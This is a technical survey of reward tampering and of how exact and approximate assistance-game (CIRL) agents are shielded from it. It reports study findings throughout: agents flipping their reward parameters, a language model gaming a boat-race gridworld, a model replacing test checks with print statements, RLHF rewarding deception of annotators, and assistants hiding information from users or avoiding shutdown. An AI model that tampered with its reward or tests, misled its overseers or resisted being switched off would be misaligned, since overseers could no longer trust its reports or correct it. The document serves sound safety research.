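# Whether approximate assistance-game solvers keep the protection against reward tampering

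## Reward tampering and assistance games

Reward tampering happens when an AI system raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score, instead of doing the task the score should measure. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards one goal, and only the person knows what the goal is. The machine never sees a score. It succeeds to the extent that the person gets what they want, which it has to infer from what the person does. In theory, this removes the reason to tamper, but large AI systems only approximate the game, and the approximations reintroduce scores.

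Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves through trial and reward. At each time step the world is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the contents of the files in a folder. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward is a number that measures how good the result is. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to what the agent has seen. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

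### Observed and intended reward

The standard model assumes that collecting the rewards amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and distinguished the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Typically, a program computes the observed reward from sensors or data, and there is often a channel through which a user can correct the program. This whole process is in the same world as the agent, so the agent's actions may be able to affect it.

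Their running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The grid holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and does not want the rocks there. Two reward parameters, each either +1 or −1, fix the observed reward at every step:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

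The reward parameters are tiles on the grid, and the agent flips a parameter's value by stepping on its tile. The user is also a tile, and visiting it sets the parameters to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values are initially reversed, so the agent needs the correction. Three policies give the following results.

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
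|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1, brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the policy in the bottom row. It observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The observed column doesn't show the failure, because this policy has the highest observed reward of the three. In the middle row, the agent alters nothing but keeps away from the user. Everitt and colleagues count that as tampering too, because the designer was relying on the visit.

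Agents do learn to tamper with their reward. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard agent on a variant of the grid where words on the floor describe the reward and the agent can push them. It quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. It collected more reward than an agent built to evaluate its plans by the current reward description, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

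### Tampering and gaming

Reward-function tampering means changing the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. The rocks-and-diamonds agent changes the program when it flips a parameter. Whether an act counts as tampering depends on the designer's assumptions and cannot be determined from the MDP alone. Flipping certain tiles counts as tampering only given the information that they represent the reward function.

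Input tampering falsifies the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a second grid, where the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's current view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, this also blinds the agent, which may deter it if it needs to see for some other purpose. That deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

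Gaming, by contrast, exploits a badly written reward without interfering with the reward process. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of older safety gridworlds, including a boat race that rewards stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and straight back off instead of going round the track. It scored 12.66 on the hidden measure of real progress, where the maximum is about 45. This may be partly because the model did not know the task, which the prompts did not state. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, improved from −9.06 to 21.96 once the prompt told it to complete laps. In a tomato-watering gridworld, GPT-5-mini observed a reward of 13.26 but had a hidden score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao interpret that gap as a sign that the model was exploiting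 the observation channel, which would make it input tampering rather than gaming.

Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent exploits an intact reward function by falsifying its input. They class behavior as input tampering if the agent has changed the relation between the facts and the reward function's input. The boat in the race has not changed that relation, so its behavior is gaming but not input tampering.

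For language models, the obvious target for tampering is a test suite. In the coding testbed of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model with write access to its own evaluation replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so the test always passed. The researchers gave it that access to make the behaviour easy to study, and they do not present it as a normal configuration. The damage can also last beyond one task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite the code around themselves from one iteration to the next, so a corrupted component passes to every later version.

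### The assistance game

One response to all this is to guard the reward process better. Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of conference slides, located the fault in the mathematics instead: "reward signals are not actual rewards". In his account a reward signal is something a human does, and it carries information about the true reward, which stays where it was. The assistance game turns this into a formal problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it, under the name CIRL, as a game between a human H and a robot R with these parts:

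- a set of world states $S$;
- a set of actions $A_H$ for the human and another, $A_R$, for the robot;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goal parameters $\theta$, which only the human observes;
- a reward function $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ that both players share;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and goals, which both players know;
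- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Chance draws a starting state and a goal from the prior. The human sees both and the robot sees only the state. At each step both act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves on. The best pair of policies $(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ maximises

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\Big].$$

In the definition, both players "receive" the reward at each step, which can be misleading. The robot's policy takes states and actions as input, but not the reward. A theorist uses the reward to evaluate the robot from outside.

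The robot therefore works with a belief, a probability distribution $b(\theta)$ over the possible goals given the history so far. To update it, the robot needs a human model: an account $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$ of how a person with goal $\theta$ acts. After each human action, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta),$$

so a goal gains weight if it made the observed action likely. A common choice, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use as the starting point of their analysis, is the Boltzmann model. It sets $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a_H; \theta))$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action for a person with that goal. With $\beta$ near zero the simulated person acts at random. With a very large $\beta$ they choose only the best actions.

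Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the robot initially considers every $\theta$ equally likely, its average $\theta$ is 0.5 and its best choice is 50 of each, which has an expected worth of 50, against 45 for either alternative. Suppose the human makes two paperclips. If the robot assumes the human chooses whatever is worth most immediately, it infers that $\theta$ is above 0.5. Its average $\theta$ rises to 0.75, which gives 90 paperclips an expected worth of 67.5, so the robot changes its plan without having read a reward.

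A real person might not behave like that model. For a human with $\theta = 0.52$, making two paperclips is worth 1.04 and prompts the robot to make 90 more, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. So this human does better by making one of each, which is a way of teaching the robot. The robot's model of the human doesn't include teaching, so the robot concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, the only value at which the modeled human would make one of each. The error is harmless here, but in general the accuracy of the robot's belief depends on the accuracy of its human model.

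### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most developers of chat assistants use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the assistant towards answers with a high predicted rating. That prediction is an observed reward, so the assistant can game it by finding answers that the rating model overvalues, and it can also influence the ratings themselves. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF rewards deception when an assistant fools annotators into approving unhelpful answers. They add that rating single answers discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly object that approval of an output tends not to reflect its later effects.

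In an assistance game the human is a player, rather than an outside source of feedback as in RLHF, so the assistant treats a thumbs-up as a human action $a_H$ that gives evidence about $\theta$. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task $\theta$ could be the set of tests that the program should pass. The assistant then gains nothing by rewriting a test file on disk, because the tests the user had in mind still define success.

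### Origins

The assistance game grew out of two earlier models, and the difference between them matters for large systems. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied hidden-goal MDPs. A user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant sees the state and the user's actions but not the goal. The user follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. Even with the user's policy fixed and every action deterministic, deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

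Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human as a decision-maker rather than as part of the environment, which gives the human a reason to teach the robot. They also proved that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

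Researchers building larger solvers have mostly returned to the older approach of fixing a human model first and then looking for the assistant's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting single-agent problem an assistance POMDP. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to language-model assistants, where $\theta$ is a user's intent written in ordinary language and a prompted language model simulates the user. Fixing the human model makes the problem manageable, but the assistant's behavior is then optimal only for the modeled human.

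Uncertainty about the goal does not by itself protect against reward tampering. Russell observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that if nothing can ever resolve the uncertainty, an agent can average over the possible goals and is left with a fixed objective, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, the machine receives evidence about the goal while it acts. Russell concludes in his 2017 slides that an agent that hijacks the source of its reward signals therefore only loses information. A causal argument supports this conclusion for exactly solved games.

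Everitt and colleagues class cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a design that needs no implemented reward function "at least on a conceptual level", though they add that concrete algorithms may still use one. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, learned from rewards that a simulator computed, and developers also train language-model assistants on scores. The exact game has no reward signal for an agent to tamper with, but every large system learns from numbers that some process has to produce, which raises the question of how much of the protection remains.

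## Why an exactly solved assistance game gives no reason to tamper

An agent has a reason to change something only if it can change it and the change would raise whatever the agent maximises. For a standard reinforcement learning agent, the reward parameters can meet both conditions. In an assistance game, the assistant cannot change the goal parameters θ, because the human already has the goal when the assistant starts to act. The assistant can still influence the evidence from which it learns θ, so a full argument has to cover that evidence too.

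### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues develop the argument using causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one node may directly affect another. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides.

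In their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event causes more reward. Causes act only along the arrows, so influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a version of this rule for diagrams with a single decision. Let $U$ be the agent's total utility. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would get if X responded as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else responded to its actual choice. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy,

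$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes. If no directed path runs through X, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In the first case X takes the same value whatever the agent chooses, and in the second its value makes no difference. Either way the two sides are equal and there is no incentive.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. For any diagram that has such a path, some numerical relationships between the nodes create the incentive, but others may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and if it omits a real causal link, it may appear to rule out an incentive that the design does create.

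One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have a reason to change the opinions. It might make users more emotional because emotional users click more predictably. The proposed fix is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but the system still has a reason to pick posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had not influenced them.

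The same path condition applies to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later paper on what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility.

### From the standard agent to direct learning

In the diagram for a standard agent with a modifiable reward function, the first action affects the next state and may also affect the next reward parameters. Both feed into the reward. The user wants the agent to work along the path

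$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2,$$

but there is a second path,

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2,$$

and that one is reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. They say "may" because of cases such as a reward function that already gives every state the maximum, which leaves nothing to gain.

One way to close the second path is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function. The agent still has a reason to protect that function if it foresees that its later decisions will follow whatever reward function is then in place. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no such reason, and it gathers diamonds as intended once the user has corrected it. However, it cannot prepare for corrections it has not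 yet received.

Everitt and colleagues use the term "direct learning" for designs in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself and treats everything the user provides as evidence about it, whether demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions or corrections. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning belongs to this class, with the human's actions as the evidence. In the diagram, arrows run from θ to the rewards and to the user's data, but no arrow runs into θ, so the agent has no path for tampering with the goal.

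It can affect the data, for example by asking a question or by keeping away from the user. A path through the data does lead to reward:

$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Here $D_2$ is what the user provides at the second step. The path passes through $A_2$, the agent's own later decision, and the data can affect reward only by changing that decision. Under a second rule, if every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the node is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes the same distinction between incentives for control and incentives for information. In its fitness-tracker example, the agent has an incentive to control the user's physical activity directly, while the step count and the tracker's firmware matter only for the information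 they supply.

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to apply this rule to the user's data:

- The data do not affect the state of the world directly.
- The data reveal nothing about how the world moves from one state to the next.
- The data do not enter the reward.

Their Claim 4 is that, under these assumptions, a direct learning agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to learn more about the intended reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would ignore that source.

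Some data break the assumptions. A spoken command that also starts a machine affects the state. A user's reaction to a blocked corridor reveals something about the map. In a general assistance game, the human's actions are the data, and they also affect the world. Both the transition rule and the reward function in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition take $a_H$ as an input. In their paperclip example, the two items the human makes have value in themselves. An assistant may therefore want to influence the human's actions for their results, apart from what they reveal. Claim 4 doesn't cover that motive. Even with this motive, the assistant isn't rewarded for believing something false, but showing this requires a closer look at how the exact agent scores its plans.

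### How the exact agent scores a plan

Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for direct learning as their Algorithm 4. The agent starts with a prior over θ, a likelihood (the probability of any sequence of states and user data given θ and the agent's behaviour) and the history so far. It then does the following for each possible policy:

1. It imagines a complete future under that policy, including the data that the user would provide along the way.
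2. It applies Bayes' rule to the whole imagined history, which gives the belief about θ that it would hold at the end.
3. It scores each future state by its expected reward under that final belief.
4. It adds up the scores and averages the totals over all the futures the policy might lead to, weighted by their probability.

The agent follows the policy with the highest average. In symbols, with $h$ for a complete history, the score of a policy is

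$$V^\pi = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, R(h; \theta),$$

where $R(h;\theta)$ is the total reward of that history for a person with goal θ.

To see what the second step achieves, suppose the user is equally likely to want a diamond or a rock, and the agent can deliver only one item. A user who wants a diamond values it at 10, a user who wants a rock values it at 1, and the wrong item is worth nothing. The agent could ask the user which item they want, or it could rig the message channel so that the answer is always "diamond".

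| Plan | Report the agent receives | Final belief in "diamond" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond at once | None | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ask, then deliver what the user names | "Diamond" or "rock", even odds | 1 or 0 | 5.5 |
| Rig the channel, then deliver a diamond | Always "diamond" | 0.5 | 5 |

An agent that believed every report would score the rigged plan at 10 and choose it. The exact agent knows that a rigged channel reports "diamond" whatever the user wants, so by Bayes' rule the report leaves its belief at 0.5. The rigged plan then scores no better than delivering a diamond without asking, and the agent chooses to ask honestly because that scores higher.

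This result depends on a likelihood that describes rigged channels correctly. The designer has to supply that likelihood, because the agent never observes θ and so cannot use it to check the likelihood. The example also depends on the agent scoring each future by the belief it would hold in that future. An agent that planned with a fixed guess of θ would see no value in asking.

The agent might instead leave the channel alone and rewrite the code that turns reports into beliefs. Under Algorithm 4, this does not raise the plan's score either, because the agent applies its current updating rule to the imagined data and ignores what a corrupted updater would later conclude.

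### Conservation of expected evidence

The example is a case of a general fact about Bayesian updating. Take the belief that the agent would hold after each possible history, and average these beliefs by how likely the histories are:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(\theta \mid h)\big] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, P(\theta \mid h, \pi) = \sum_h P(\theta, h \mid \pi)$$

$$= P(\theta \mid \pi) = b(\theta).$$

The last step holds because the human's goal does not depend on what the assistant decides to do. The assistant's average later belief therefore equals its present belief under every policy, a property called conservation of expected evidence. An agent can choose an experiment that will move its belief a long way, but not one that it expects to raise or lower the belief on average. In the example, asking honestly moves the belief in "diamond" to 1 or to 0 with equal probability, while rigging leaves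 it at 0.5.

An agent might seem to profit from steering its belief towards goals that are easy to satisfy. To see why an exact one does not, exchange the order of the sums in its score:

$$V^\pi = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_h P(h \mid \theta, \pi)\, R(h; \theta).$$

The agent's later belief no longer appears in the score, which is calculated from the present belief, the course of events under each goal, and the reward a person with that goal would actually get. In worlds where the user wants a rock, delivering a diamond still scores zero, even if the agent has by then convinced itself that the user wants a diamond. Later beliefs affect the score only through the actions they lead to, and those actions score best when they fit the user's actual goal.

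This second formula requires none of the three assumptions behind Claim 4. It holds even when the human's actions change the world and enter the reward. But it does require the probabilities in both formulas to come from one consistent model in which θ is a fixed fact.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examined agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process, ρ, by the probability it gives each reward function after a complete history. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come from learning about the environment μ:

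$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

In an exactly solved assistance game, the environment determines which reward function is right, if we count the human's goal as part of the environment. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in.

They also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the average reward function it ends up with is the same under every policy. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, by the calculation that gives conservation of expected evidence. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable, and their chess example shows why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, it has an even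 chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

Conserving the average is therefore not enough, because the swap leaves the average unchanged but changes which reward function goes with which side. An exact Bayesian agent cannot make that change to θ, because its actions do not alter the fact that θ describes. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if one may enlarge the set of possible environments and redefine the reward functions in them. Within the original set, a process can still be unriggable but influenceable.

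Their experiments show what agents do when these properties are missing. An agent on a four-by-three grid represents a child who has to choose between two careers. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent asks determines its reward function, which until then is an equal mix of the two. The father is nearer than the mother, but the researchers count the mother's answer as correct.

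They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which pursues the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed policy of going straight to the mother. They trained both with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the best policies the agents learned.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
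|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, even odds | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

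The case where both parents would say "doctor" is the closest to reward tampering. The agent's model of the world already contains the answer, but the agent avoids asking so that it can keep its easier, half-banker reward function. An exact Bayesian agent could not be in this position. If it were certain that the answer would be "doctor" and trusted that answer, then by conservation of expected evidence it would already believe "doctor".

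In the first row the agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it knows, because only asking changes its reward function. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when, after some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy for it is certain to do worse than another policy on every one of them. An agent with an unriggable process therefore never chooses such a policy.

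The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that maximises whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write one itself. If the agent instead maximises the reward function the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the counterfactual case.

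All of these designs share a practical difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean. Designers of an assistance game have to do the same, and they do it by specifying the prior and the human model.

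### Unwelcome ways of learning

The exact agent still has an incentive to gather information, and Claim 4 does not limit how it does so. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. This is not tampering, because the agent aims to make its belief more accurate, and uninfluenceable learning does not prevent it.

The shared reward gives the agent some reason for restraint. In the diamond-and-rock example, the answer to the question is worth 0.5, the difference between 5.5 and 5. The agent will accept any way of getting the answer that carries a smaller penalty than this under $R$. If every θ in the model assigns coercion a large penalty, the exact agent asks politely or not at all. If the modeller left that penalty out, the agent has no reason to avoid coercion. Answers are worth less to the agent as it becomes more certain, so the risk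 is greatest early on, when it knows least about what the user would object to.

### When neither player sees everything

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human and the robot both see the full state of the world. People who use AI assistants usually see much less, such as a summary of a web search or the last lines of a log. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an optimal assistant would ever interfere with what the human sees when each player has its own, possibly incomplete, observations.

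Under their definition, one signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it by deleting or scrambling parts of the other without knowing the state. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. For example, an assistant interferes if it withholds a log that it could have shown with the same effect on the world and the immediate reward.

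In the simplest case, the optimal assistant reveals its own failures. It has to install CUDA, the software for running computations on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does not run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human feedback, where earlier work had found an incentive to hide error messages. They also prove that if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine everything the assistant sees, then some optimal pair of policies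 involves no interfering action.

But when the assistant knows something the human does not, it can have a reason to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose the human asks for a list of ten CUDA versions and sees which are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible with the other software. The assistant can only hide entries from the list. Its optimal policy is to hide the incompatible versions, and the human then picks any version that is left. In this game, every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions.

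Whether this deprives the human of information depends on what the human knows about the assistant. Someone who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies that does not interfere in this second sense. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world despite the interference. Real users rarely know an assistant's policy in that detail, so the result for single actions is probably more relevant in practice.

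The assistant's second reason to interfere is to learn θ. In another example, the human picks one of two computers on a cluster, and the assistant later picks one for the human. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. If both machines have ordinary processors, the human's choice reveals only the brand preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, so that the choice reveals the preference that matters later, but the human may then get a slightly worse machine now. In the paper, the first choice is worth at most 1 and the later one 10.

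This is the information motive that Claim 4 does not rule out. The assistant falsifies what the human sees to make the human's behaviour more informative, and its belief about θ becomes more accurate. Some optimal solutions involve no interference, but they require the human to use the choice as a code, for instance by taking the first machine to signal a liking for graphics chips. If the human simply picks the machine that looks best, the assistant interferes in every optimal solution. Letting the assistant send messages to the human does not change this.

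The third reason is human error. Suppose a command has two possible flags, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other, with even odds. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact difference, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. Emmons and colleagues model the human with the Boltzmann formula at β = 1, so mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. With the manual, the human chooses wrongly about 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.862. With the summary, the human expects a difference of 4 and chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time. The expected value rises to 3.928, so the assistant does better by withholding the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β some game creates this incentive, even if neither player has private information.

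The effect depends on taking the Boltzmann formula literally. A real reader of the manual would see that one flag is better and would have little reason to choose the other just because the gap is small. The more general point that people sometimes decide better with less to read is plausible, but the formula doesn't represent the effort of reading.

If the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, it has no need to interfere in the version-list example, because it can simply say which versions are compatible. If the human can also message the assistant in this way, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere and the human acts straightforwardly. Both results also assume that each side understands the other's messages and that the human plays optimally, so they do not cover the Boltzmann case.

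To see how the incentives trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of each product and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula. Over 30,000 trials per setting, they found the following:

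- When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself.
- When the human was more rational, hiding some products still helped, but hiding too many wasted what the human knew.
- When the assistant had no private information, every additional hidden product lowered the payoff.
- The more the assistant could see, the more products it paid to hide.

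The simulated human follows a formula and never reacts to the hiding, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

None of this is reward tampering, because in each case the assistant raises the reward that the human actually gets. The version-list and manual-page examples involve no uncertainty about θ, since the model contains only one possible goal. The assistant interferes in those examples because the reward depends on the human's choice, a motive that Claim 4 excludes by assumption. But from outside, an assistant that hides entries or shows a false specification for the user's benefit may look just like one that is protecting its score. A test that counts all interference as tampering would wrongly fail an optimal assistant.

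Partial observation has a similar effect on shutdown. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that can act or let the human switch it off. They found that in optimal play, the assistant sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. More communication between the two never lowers their shared expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the assistant defer to the human less often.

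Exact solutions are also hard to compute. Algorithm 4 loops over every policy and every possible future. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction to a single-agent problem has a hidden state for every combination of world state and goal, and the planner must work with probability distributions over all of them. When both players observe only part of the state, finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so no efficient general method exists. Emmons and colleagues note that the game becomes an ordinary POMDP if the players share all their private information, but solving a POMDP is still PSPACE-complete.

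## AssistanceZero: solving a large assistance game with neural networks

Those hardness results describe worst cases, but ordinary assistance games also become too large to solve exactly very quickly. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction, a single planner chooses two things at every step: an action for the robot, and a rule for the human that assigns an action to each possible goal. With $|A_H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ goals, the planner has

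$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

options per step. Three human actions and six goals already allow 729 different rules for the human, and each additional goal triples that number.

### Early solvers

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed the exponent in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The human knows θ, so once the planner has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate how a person with each goal would best respond and discard every other decision rule for the human. That leaves only $|A_R|$ options per step, and the solution is still optimal. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its long-run value.

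They tested it on a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe and both players earn a reward of 1 for making the right dish. With two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory at four. The new method solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. In some solutions, the human's behavior teaches the robot which dish to make. In one game, a human who wants a sandwich starts by doing nothing, and the robot infers that they want a sandwich because a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

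Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together, without explicit planning, on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. The principal network stood in for the human and received the kind to collect as an input, while the assistant network had to infer it from the principal's movements. Both learned from a shared reward of +1 for each right object and −1 for each wrong one. When each move by the principal reduced the reward by 0.4, the assistant learned to do most of the collecting. The pair earned 3.6 on average, 3.2 of it through the assistant, while a principal trained to work alone earned 1.2.

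Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the scores matched those of the two networks playing together, so the assistant had trouble inferring which fruit people wanted rather than coordinating with them. Woodward and colleagues attribute this trouble to the assistant adapting too closely to its training partner.

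### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Earlier studies of assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with far more goals in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 possible actions because every combination of cell and block type counts separately. Most are invalid at any given moment, since players can reach only nearby cells and cannot break air.

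The hidden goal θ is a second grid that contains the finished house. Only the human sees this grid. The assistant sees the current blocks, the positions of both players and who last changed each cell. The players cannot send messages, so the assistant has to infer the house from how the human moves and builds. Digging out a foundation once the human has marked its outline requires little knowledge of θ, while adding the final decorations requires much more.

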